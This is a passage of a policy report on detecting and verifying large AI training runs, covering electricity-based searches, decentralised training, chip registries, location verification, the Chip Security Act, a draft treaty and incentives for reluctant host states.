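Parshall estimates how many American sites inspectors would have to visit to find a covert training run. The study assumes that utilities share trustworthy records and that the chips run on grid power. Sixteen H100s use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes, so an ordinary house is an unlikely location. At a business, chips with their own meter would also stand out because they use power so steadily. In one sample of 796 large buildings, only six had such a constant load.

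Chips that share a meter with a larger business do not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites that could hide 16 chips. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP among 130 of them, and inspectors visit a fraction *f* of all the possible hosts over two years:

- The chance that they miss every hidden site is about (1 − *f*)^130.
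- For that chance to be 5%, *f* must be about 2.3%.
- 2.3% × 235,000 ≈ 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year.

At this rate, inspectors would have about an even chance of finding at least one site within six months, and nearly an 80% chance within a year. The American workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. If inspectors failed to recognise the chips on half their visits, they would need about twice as many visits to have the same chance of finding a site.

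Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. For a run of 10^25 FLOP spread thinly over two years, Parshall calculates that inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 under less favourable assumptions. If the developer instead put about 2,000 chips in one place, 329 visits a year would be enough, because fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide them. Even fewer sites could hide the 3,200-chip cluster.

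Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall about electricity records, but they ask whether the size of a load alone can identify a data centre. Parshall uses the records to narrow the search and then relies on inspectors. The two analyses are compatible, and together they suggest that electricity records are useful mainly to a government that can follow them up.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, dealt with cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites. It compared the power it sent out with the power it billed, and theft fell by more than 80%. This comparison would not reveal an AI developer that pays its bills. Searching customers' records also raises privacy objections. When Sacramento's utility gave police lists of heavy users, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,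 sued.

All of this depends on the host country. In a permissive country, the utility may not share its records and foreign inspectors cannot enter the building. Satellites are also unreliable below 10 megawatts, so a foreign government looking for the 3,200-chip cluster would have to rely mostly on purchase records, intelligence and informants.

### Why does distance cost efficiency?

A developer could also divide one training run among many sites, but in ordinary training the chips have to exchange results at every step. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

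DiLoCo, a training method published in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500, before the sites combine their changes. They can also compress the changes before sending them.

Both shortcuts make training less efficient. The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. Compression makes the changes less accurate. Epoch AI reports that splitting training across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre.

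Chips also sit idle while they wait for data. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested eight copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that exchanged results every 100 steps. Over links of 100 megabits a second, the chips spent only 36% of their time computing. Exchanging every 500 steps raised this to 74%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting text.

### The largest decentralised runs

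Several groups have trained models openly over the internet. The compute figures below use six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Share of the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% |

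*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training, and the software checked each participant's contribution before using it. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) puts the number of participants at about 20, each with eight B200 chips. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark considers Covenant-72B old-fashioned by 2026 standards.

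Larger runs may follow soon. In April, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reported plans for a far bigger model on the same network, though a plan is weak evidence that the method will work at that size. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Covenant-72B, a decentralised run would reach 10^25 FLOP around March 2027.

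Finding enough chips may be harder than linking them. In December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, and Epoch did not expect them to catch up this decade. But they could pass a fixed threshold without catching up. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, once reached a combined speed high enough to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold.

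All these projects recruited participants publicly and published their results. They show that the technique works at a moderate scale, but not that a developer could keep such a run secret.

### What this means for thresholds

A threshold that counts the chips at each site is the easiest to avoid, because a developer can divide a training run among sites that are each below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs, but it would also force many ordinary businesses to report. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that divided training could exceed existing compute thresholds at extra cost, and recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

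A threshold for each customer works better if one company openly rents all the sites, but it fails if the developer uses several providers or shell companies, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring". Providers might recognise a divided run from the amount of data a customer's machines exchange and the addresses they contact, but they would have to share information with one another. These traffic patterns can also be faint. The sites training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

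Dividing the work does not avoid a threshold for the whole training run, such as the EU's, and can even push a developer over it. If a run needs 8 × 10^24 operations in one data centre, and spreading it over eight sites requires 1.5 times as many for an equally good model, the developer must use 1.2 × 10^25 operations. But a regulator would still have to prove the total, and only the developer is certain to have records from every site.

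### Who could do it?

States have the most ways to hide compute. A government can tell its utility to keep quiet, put a site on a military base and punish informants. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively conceals them. But a state that doesn't make its own AI chips has to buy or smuggle them, and a state that hosts only a few data centres would have trouble explaining a large new one. A state that can protect one large building would have little reason to divide a run among several sites, unless it feared that foreign intelligence agencies would find the building.

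A large company could pay for a 3,200-chip cluster, but its employees, lenders and suppliers would know about it. The company would be taking a serious risk if its government wanted to enforce the law, but would have many of a state's advantages if its government tolerated the project. Epoch AI describes a Chinese appliance maker that ordered $120 million of Nvidia chips through a broker. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch counts the 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

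Large companies also have lawful reasons to divide training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt run, which a company could spread over several sites because no single location can easily supply that much electricity. Sites on this scale are too big to hide, so a rule that treated every divided run as suspicious would mostly flag companies whose data centres are already publicly known.

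A criminal host could hide 100 chips without much trouble, but they would cost about $3.4 million, as much as MaxiDed took in over seven years. The 3,200-chip cluster is well beyond such a host's means, as is a divided run with the same number of chips. Criminals can make money from AI chips more easily by smuggling them to someone else, since the chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

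## How international monitoring would work

A cluster of 3,200 chips is hard to find from outside, so most plans for international monitoring involve tracking AI chips from the factory rather than searching for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, of which probably only a small fraction contain these chips. A developer can also split a training run among several buildings, but it still needs the chips to do the training.

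The proposals combine five functions. One government could run them as part of its export controls, or a group of countries could set up an agency by treaty to run them.

| Function | What it measures | Who sees the result | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Each chip's serial number, owner and site | Manufacturers, owners and the monitoring body | Less than a year to set up |
| Location verification | How quickly a chip answers a server at a known place | Whoever runs the servers | In use as software; at least two years from a version that could resist a state |
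| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Inspectors | Possible now, if the host country agrees |
| Power and network measurement | Electricity use, and data entering and leaving | Inspectors, or whoever reads the meters | Limits on data flow need only small changes to existing equipment |
| Workload checks | Whether a chip ran the job its operator declared | Inspectors, a trusted data centre or a secure processor | Mostly still research |

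The readiness estimates come mainly from *Mechanisms*, which assumes the opponent is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. A tool that such a state could defeat might still catch a smuggler or a small cloud company.

### A registry of every chip

Manufacturers would enter each new chip in the registry, and owners would report where they installed it and when they sold or moved it. Inspectors would then check the entries against the machines.

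They would not have to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 3,200 of them to a secret building. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips:

- The chance that any one of them is present is 96.8%.
- The chance that 93 of them are all present is 0.968^93 ≈ 5%.

Checking 93 chips therefore gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At Megaspeed, where Nvidia found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported GPUs, a random sample of seven would probably have been enough. But this only works if the operator doesn't have time to bring the missing chips back or put their serial numbers on other machines. The check also doesn't show where a missing chip went.

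A registry would be hard to complete because millions of AI chips were already in use when *Mechanisms* appeared, and nobody had tracked them centrally. Manufacturers' sales records would help to find many of them. The registry would also list a chip's owner, who is often not the company using it. For example, the entries for Aolani's chips in Malaysia could be accurate without naming ByteDance as the user.

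### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location by answering messages from a server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

- 10 ms ÷ 2 = 5 ms in each direction
- 5 ms × 200 km = 1,000 km

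The chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, and the landmark is across the border in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip that sent it is not in Shenzhen.

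A chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. A reply after 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a bad connection. If no reply comes, a smuggler may have the chip, or its owner may have switched it off for repairs. A regulator could deal with this by requiring owners to prove that their chips are near a landmark, with a visit to any chip that doesn't give a fast reply during the month.

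According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it might not tell Johor from Singapore, and it would not reveal that an owner had moved chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared building across town.

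The most serious weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracted it from a chip in Shenzhen could put it in a machine in Johor, which would then respond in the chip's place. *Mechanisms* notes that the H100 already has such a key but describes it as unlikely to survive an attack by a capable state. New chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop and test, and other countries would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a backdoor.

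### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. The software uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

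The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. An earlier report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a milder version in which cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

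A neocloud that wants to buy more chips has good reason to comply, but a smuggler who has already resold the chips does not, and neither does a company that Nvidia doesn't class as a neocloud. Nvidia also earns money from sales that honest tracking might stop. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia is appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board. But a foreign government would probably want someone outside the company to check the records.

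### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

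Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. His approval was the last that supporters needed to attach the measures, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In early December the Act was still not law, and congressional leaders had not yet released the defence bill's final text.

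The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose among several kinds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. These options differ greatly in strength, since a company can sign a statement without anyone seeing its chips, as Megaspeed could have done for its missing 50,000 GPUs.

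Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones, so an operator with advance warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, also considers the maximum interval of a year between audits too long. A 3,200-chip cluster could finish four training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. The Commerce Department could fix both problems by auditing more often and without notice, since the bill sets only a maximum interval and "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits.

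The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it difficult to argue that rough location checks are infeasible, but it does not show that the checks could withstand a government trying to fool them.

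Nvidia has also said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the text explicitly avoids requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Leaving these out should reassure foreign buyers, but it also means a smuggled chip can fail every location check and keep working.

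Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, verified before they could connect. A regulator could then stop a smuggled chip without finding it. Anyone who stole or abused the licensing system could also shut down lawful customers, which is the danger Nvidia described in its objection.

Supporters also present tracking as a way to sell more chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) suggested that tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian cloud company that now needs a licence for every purchase might be willing to accept tracking in return.

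### Inspecting the building

On-site inspection requires the least new technology but the most political consent. Inspectors would count chips, check a sample of serial numbers, and install cameras and perimeter controls so that no one could remove chips unnoticed between visits. They could also see whether the chips form one linked cluster, which a registry based on sales records would not show.

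Weapons treaties offer some precedents. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and X-ray some of them, but could not routinely enter the factories. AI inspectors would need more access than this, because they could learn only part of what the chips are doing from the power lines and cables outside a data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a closer precedent. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

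Nuclear material is easier to find than chips because it gives off radiation that instruments can detect, whereas an AI server looks like any other computer from a distance. *Mechanisms* therefore predicts that lost or stolen chips will be difficult to recover, and focuses more on keeping them from leaving known sites.

### Metering electricity and data

An inspector who finds 3,200 chips in a building doesn't know what they were used for the month before. Meters could record the chips' electricity use and the data passing between them, both of which tend to differ between training and inference. But according to *Mechanisms*, power readings alone probably couldn't identify a workload if a state were trying to disguise it. The readings would be more useful if inspectors could briefly see the operator's code and learn what readings each declared job normally produces.

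A more promising method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the huge volume of adjustments that chips exchange during training.

Suppose such a group answers users at a combined rate of 100,000 tokens a second, with four bytes per token. It needs to send about 3.2 megabits a second, so inspectors limit the link to 10. The operator then tries to use many such groups to train a model that produces 800 GB of adjustments at each exchange:

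- 800 GB × 8 = 6.4 million megabits
- 6.4 million ÷ 10 = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days for one exchange

A thousand exchanges would take 20 years. But if the developer compressed the adjustments 100-fold, each exchange would take less than two hours. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as compression improved, and the limit might eventually interfere with ordinary users, especially those who generate images or video.

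The group of 128 chips could also train a model by itself. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but about 226 days to reach 10^24. A treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need smaller groups or additional checks.

### Checking what a chip has computed

The idea of verifying the training itself goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the parameters change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model.

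An inspector would later choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer which training run produced those fingerprints. The inspector could then repeat short segments of that run to check that the declared data and code lead to a model with the same fingerprints. If the developer had secretly trained a larger model, the fingerprints on its chips would match no honest record. The plan also depends on monitoring chip sales, because a developer could avoid these checks by using chips the inspector doesn't know about.

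*Mechanisms* builds on this with "compute accounting", in which a data centre tries to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a prohibited run. Consider a site with 5,000 H100s over 90 days:

- 5,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 10.8 million chip-hours
- A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours
- 10.8 million − 6.9 million = 3.9 million chip-hours

If inspectors can verify that the site spent more than 3.9 million chip-hours on permitted work, the remaining hours are too few for the run, and the operator can keep their use private. But two such sites could have nearly 14 million unexplained chip-hours between them, so an agency that cleared each site separately could miss a run split across both. The agency would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site that might be cooperating.

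Inspectors can't repeat a developer's work without access to its code and data. *Mechanisms* suggests repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, but calls building one a "tall order". Alternatively, a secure processor attached to each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. A tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. One version of the processor might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be attached to existing chips. Every government involved would still have to trust that nobody had hidden a flaw in the processor.

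### A verification plan for a training limit

*Mechanisms* describes how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit on training compute, though it does not propose a particular treaty. Each country would first declare its data centres, and inspectors would compare the chips there with the registry. They would then exclude sites that could not contribute to a large training run. The operator of each remaining site would have to account for the site's chip-hours.

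Excluding sites from monitoring saves a lot of work, but it becomes riskier as methods for dividing training across sites improve. *Mechanisms* therefore concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The plan aims to make cheating many times harder, so no single check has to be perfect. For example, if a prohibited run took over 100 times as long, a 90-day run would take about 25 years. Where the technology is not ready, governments can often give inspectors access instead, such as by posting them in a building whose chips can't yet report on their own activity. According to the plan, many agreements could be verified in this way even if governments needed them very soon. By its own account, most of the methods it describes need years of research, so this optimism relies heavily on governments agreeing to let inspectors in.

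### A draft treaty with a 16-chip limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses many of these methods. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while still letting people use existing AI.

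The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and give written approval before training began. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Under the treaty, any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would be a "covered chip cluster". Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together on the same job. The November 2026 American rule on remote access begins at about 758 H100s, so the treaty's limit is about 47 times stricter.

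The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that number by accident.

Countries would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility and give the coalition's technical agency a register of the chips, listing their serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

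The agency would continuously verify declared facilities on site, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, meters, and repeated runs of declared jobs. If it decided that these methods could not show that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most compute rules let an operator keep working until someone finds a violation. A data centre that had done nothing wrong could therefore be shut down because inspectors lacked the technology to verify its compliance.

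A cluster at the 16-chip limit would also be far too small for inspectors to find easily. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably findable, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters they would rely on each country's own police, sales records and whistleblowers, which helps little if the country itself is hiding the chips. Other countries could request a surprise inspection, but under the draft a council would have to approve it. That council would initially consist of the United States and China and make such decisions by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

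The limit might not stay effective for long either. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so within two years a cluster of two H100s could do what once took 16. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Many scientists would probably find these restrictions harder to accept than the rules on chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

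### The methods applied to four cases

Earlier sections described a cluster rented abroad, a host that ignores official requests, a stock of smuggled chips, and a single server running an open-weight model. The table applies if the country where the machines are located has joined the system.

| Function | Rented cluster | Host that ignores requests | Smuggled chips | One server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
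| Registry | Identifies the owner, not the customer | Identifies who supplied the chips | Shows which chips should be at the declared site | Lists the server, if the rules cover it |
| Location verification | Confirms the country | Confirms an address that police may already have | Flags chips that stop answering | Confirms the country |
| Inspection | Can find links to other sites | Needs police to open the door | Finds that chips are missing | Impractical for every small server |
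| Power and network | Can suggest training | Works only if the host accepts meters | Nothing to measure until someone finds them | Looks like ordinary inference |
| Workload checks | Can measure the customer's training run | Works only if the host cooperates | No access until someone finds them | Can identify the model, not the user's purpose |

The system would help most with the rented cluster. In the earlier example, a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of three providers, keeping each lease just below the American limit. Each site would hold far more than 16 chips, so under the draft treaty it would be a declared facility where inspectors could see the training. They could stop a run above 10^24 FLOP without knowing who controlled the British shell company. However, enforcing an export control aimed at Chinese customers would still depend on finding the owner.

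The registry would show who owned the chips, so a host that ignores requests could no longer use its usual defence of passing complaints between companies. If the host rented the chips from a lawful provider, the agency could order the provider to disconnect them. If the host owned the chips, police would have to enter the building, so the country's membership in the system would matter only if the country enforced the rules.

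International monitoring would hardly affect the single server. Eight H100s are half the size of the smallest covered cluster. Eight of the newer B200s are slightly above the limit, so that server would have to be in a declared facility, but its owner could still run an existing model there. The owner could also fine-tune models in most cases. The job described earlier, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, uses less than 1% of the compute at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already released.

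### Chips already sold

Most location and workload checks work best on chips designed to support them, but older chips can stay in use for years. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad after its rule takes effect. Smugglers who already have H100s in China would not submit them for upgrades to add these checks.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. They therefore reject the argument that old chips will soon matter less because new ones will greatly outnumber them. The chips already smuggled into China can still train models, however many new chips Nvidia sells.

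Inspectors would use sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with data centre technicians and intelligence to search for old chips that lack security features. Once inspectors had found the chips, engineers could add secure processors, a job that Scher and colleagues think might take one to two years. Software updates would be quicker, but an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring could choose not to install them. Retrofitting would not help with chips that inspectors cannot find.

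### Chips made outside the system

American tracking rules apply to chips covered by American export law. A Chinese data centre using Huawei's chips would have no reason to respond to Nvidia's landmark servers. As tracking becomes more effective, untracked chips may become more attractive to developers who want to avoid monitoring.

The draft treaty deals with this by including China from the start. The treaty's agency would monitor chips, and the fast memory they need, from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop at any factory it could not monitor. Scher and colleagues argue that a secret replacement industry would be hard to build without ASML's most advanced machines. That difficulty gives the coalition time but does not rule out secret production, and China already makes some capable AI chips without those machines.

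Congress is taking a different approach with the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Supporters want it included in the same defence bill. The act could reduce the number of chips made outside American control, but it would give China no reason to open its own factories to inspectors.

### Protecting secrets

An AI company's model, training data and methods may be worth billions of dollars, and its data centre may also hold customers' private files or military work. Governments would worry that foreign inspectors were spies, and companies would worry that inspectors would help their competitors. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

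Location checks are the least intrusive, since they may reveal only the general area where a chip is. A registry is more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to target missiles or cyberattacks. Workload checks are the most sensitive, especially if inspectors need to see code.

The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site, and the agency would log its staff's access to training data. At military and other sensitive sites, inspectors could rely more on automated equipment and have less physical access. But a state that wanted to hide a training run would have a reason to call its data centre sensitive, so the agency would need automated checks at least as reliable as the inspectors they replaced. Until such checks exist and both sides trust them, a government will have to either let foreign inspectors see more than it would like or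 switch off the chips.

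## How unwilling states and companies might be brought in

Chip registries and inspections have no effect in a country that has not joined the system. A small country may decide it gains more by staying out, because developers who want to avoid inspectors will pay to put their machines there. Other governments can try to change that decision by increasing the disadvantages of staying out or the benefits of joining.

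### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of splitting the world into incompatible regimes. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold summarise the model behind this argument on ProMarket, a University of Chicago site. It is a game with three main steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate AI.
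2. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.

Companies can then also leave the market altogether.

A company that expects the government to give up at the third step has little reason to comply at the second. Suppose that complying would cost a developer $30 million in testing and delay, while moving the work abroad would cost $12 million. If the government then extended its reach, the developer would lose another $50 million. With *q* as the chance of that happening:

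- Evading costs 12 + 50*q* million dollars on average.
- This equals the $30 million cost of complying when *q* = 18 ÷ 50 = 36%.

The developer moves if *q* is below 36%. The United States tolerated the rental of American chips to Chinese companies abroad for years before it extended its reach in November 2026, so until then ByteDance and Alibaba had good reason to think *q* was low.

Lancieri and colleagues also consider how such games might combine worldwide. Countries could each keep their own rules and accept some evasion, agree on common rules, follow one powerful regulator such as the EU, or insist on fully separate regimes. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which states protect their independence where it matters most to them and cooperate elsewhere. They give compute infrastructure as one example of where states will want independence. If they are right,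 a club of like-minded countries is more likely than a worldwide agreement on compute, and some hosts will stay outside it.

### When a host country gains by staying outside

Suppose country C earns $50 million a year from customers who would leave if inspectors arrived, and running the inspections would cost it another $10 million a year. Staying outside the club is then worth $60 million a year to C. The club threatens a penalty that would cost C $150 million a year, such as refusing new chips to C's lawful data centres. The club could also offer C the use of 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $24 million a year at the October 2026 rental price.

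| Situation | Gain from staying outside | Expected penalty | Benefit of joining | C's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | $60m | None | None | Stay outside |
| C thinks a penalty is 30% likely | $60m | $45m | None | Stay outside |
| C thinks a penalty is 50% likely | $60m | $75m | None | Join |
| 30% likely, plus the chips | $60m | $45m | $24m | Join |
| C is the last haven and the penalty is certain | $260m | $150m | $24m | Stay outside |

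The last row assumes that five havens originally shared $250 million of this business. When the other four join the club, C could take over all of it, so each country that joins makes the next one harder to persuade. The $260 million is an upper limit, since some customers would give up or comply instead of moving again. But a penalty that was large enough to persuade the first few havens may be too small to persuade the last.

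C may also have motives other than money. If it wants a hidden cluster for its own intelligence service, secrecy could be worth more to it than avoiding any penalty in the table.

### What other governments can withhold or offer

| Lever | Who has to act | Where it works best | Likely effect on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chip supply | The United States and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Countries planning to build more data centres | Already in use; limits large clusters |
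| Market access | The EU and other large markets | Developers that sell to the public | Small for a private or state-run model |
| Secondary sanctions | The United States, then foreign banks and traders | Companies in third countries that need dollars | Can reduce its supplies from abroad |
| Conditional chip sales | Governments that license chip exports | Rich countries that want a lot of compute | None while a ban is in force |
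| Shared benefits | Wealthy states and companies | Countries with little compute | Small |
| Pressure on connectivity | Internet carriers and address registries | Hosts that serve foreign customers | Disrupts hosting more than training |
| Pressure on payments | Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Hosts that need many foreign customers | Already heavy; raises costs |

Control over chip supply gives the most leverage before a purchase, so it mainly affects a country's plans to expand. Under its November rule, the United States has threatened to restrict countries that tolerate evasion.

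The United States can also use the same control to offer chips in exchange for cooperation. Transformer, an AI news site, described an early example in late 2024. The Emirati company G42 wanted chips for data centres it was building with Microsoft, and said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with companies on the American export blacklist. A year later the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to G42, and as many to a Saudi company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Each allocation is about the size of the cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. If G42 does not disclose how it uses its chips, American officials could refuse to approve more the following year.

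Conditions on chip sales have to cover the buyer's customers as well as the location of the hardware. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer that a Gulf state could keep the chips and still give China cloud access, or train models and send them to China.

Restricting market access puts more pressure on developers than on hosts. President Macron wants countries to admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept the principles of the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, from March 2026, proposes that developers carry "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested each model. A country could then refuse a model without a passport even if the country could not inspect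 the data centre. But the scheme would depend on the records being true, and a model that never goes on sale would not need a passport.

A small country can set terms for its own purchases. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the summit where Macron spoke that a government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, as a "condition of the sale". This would give Barbados some protection from a service it had bought, but not from an attacker running a downloaded model on a server elsewhere.

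### Which levers would touch Russia?

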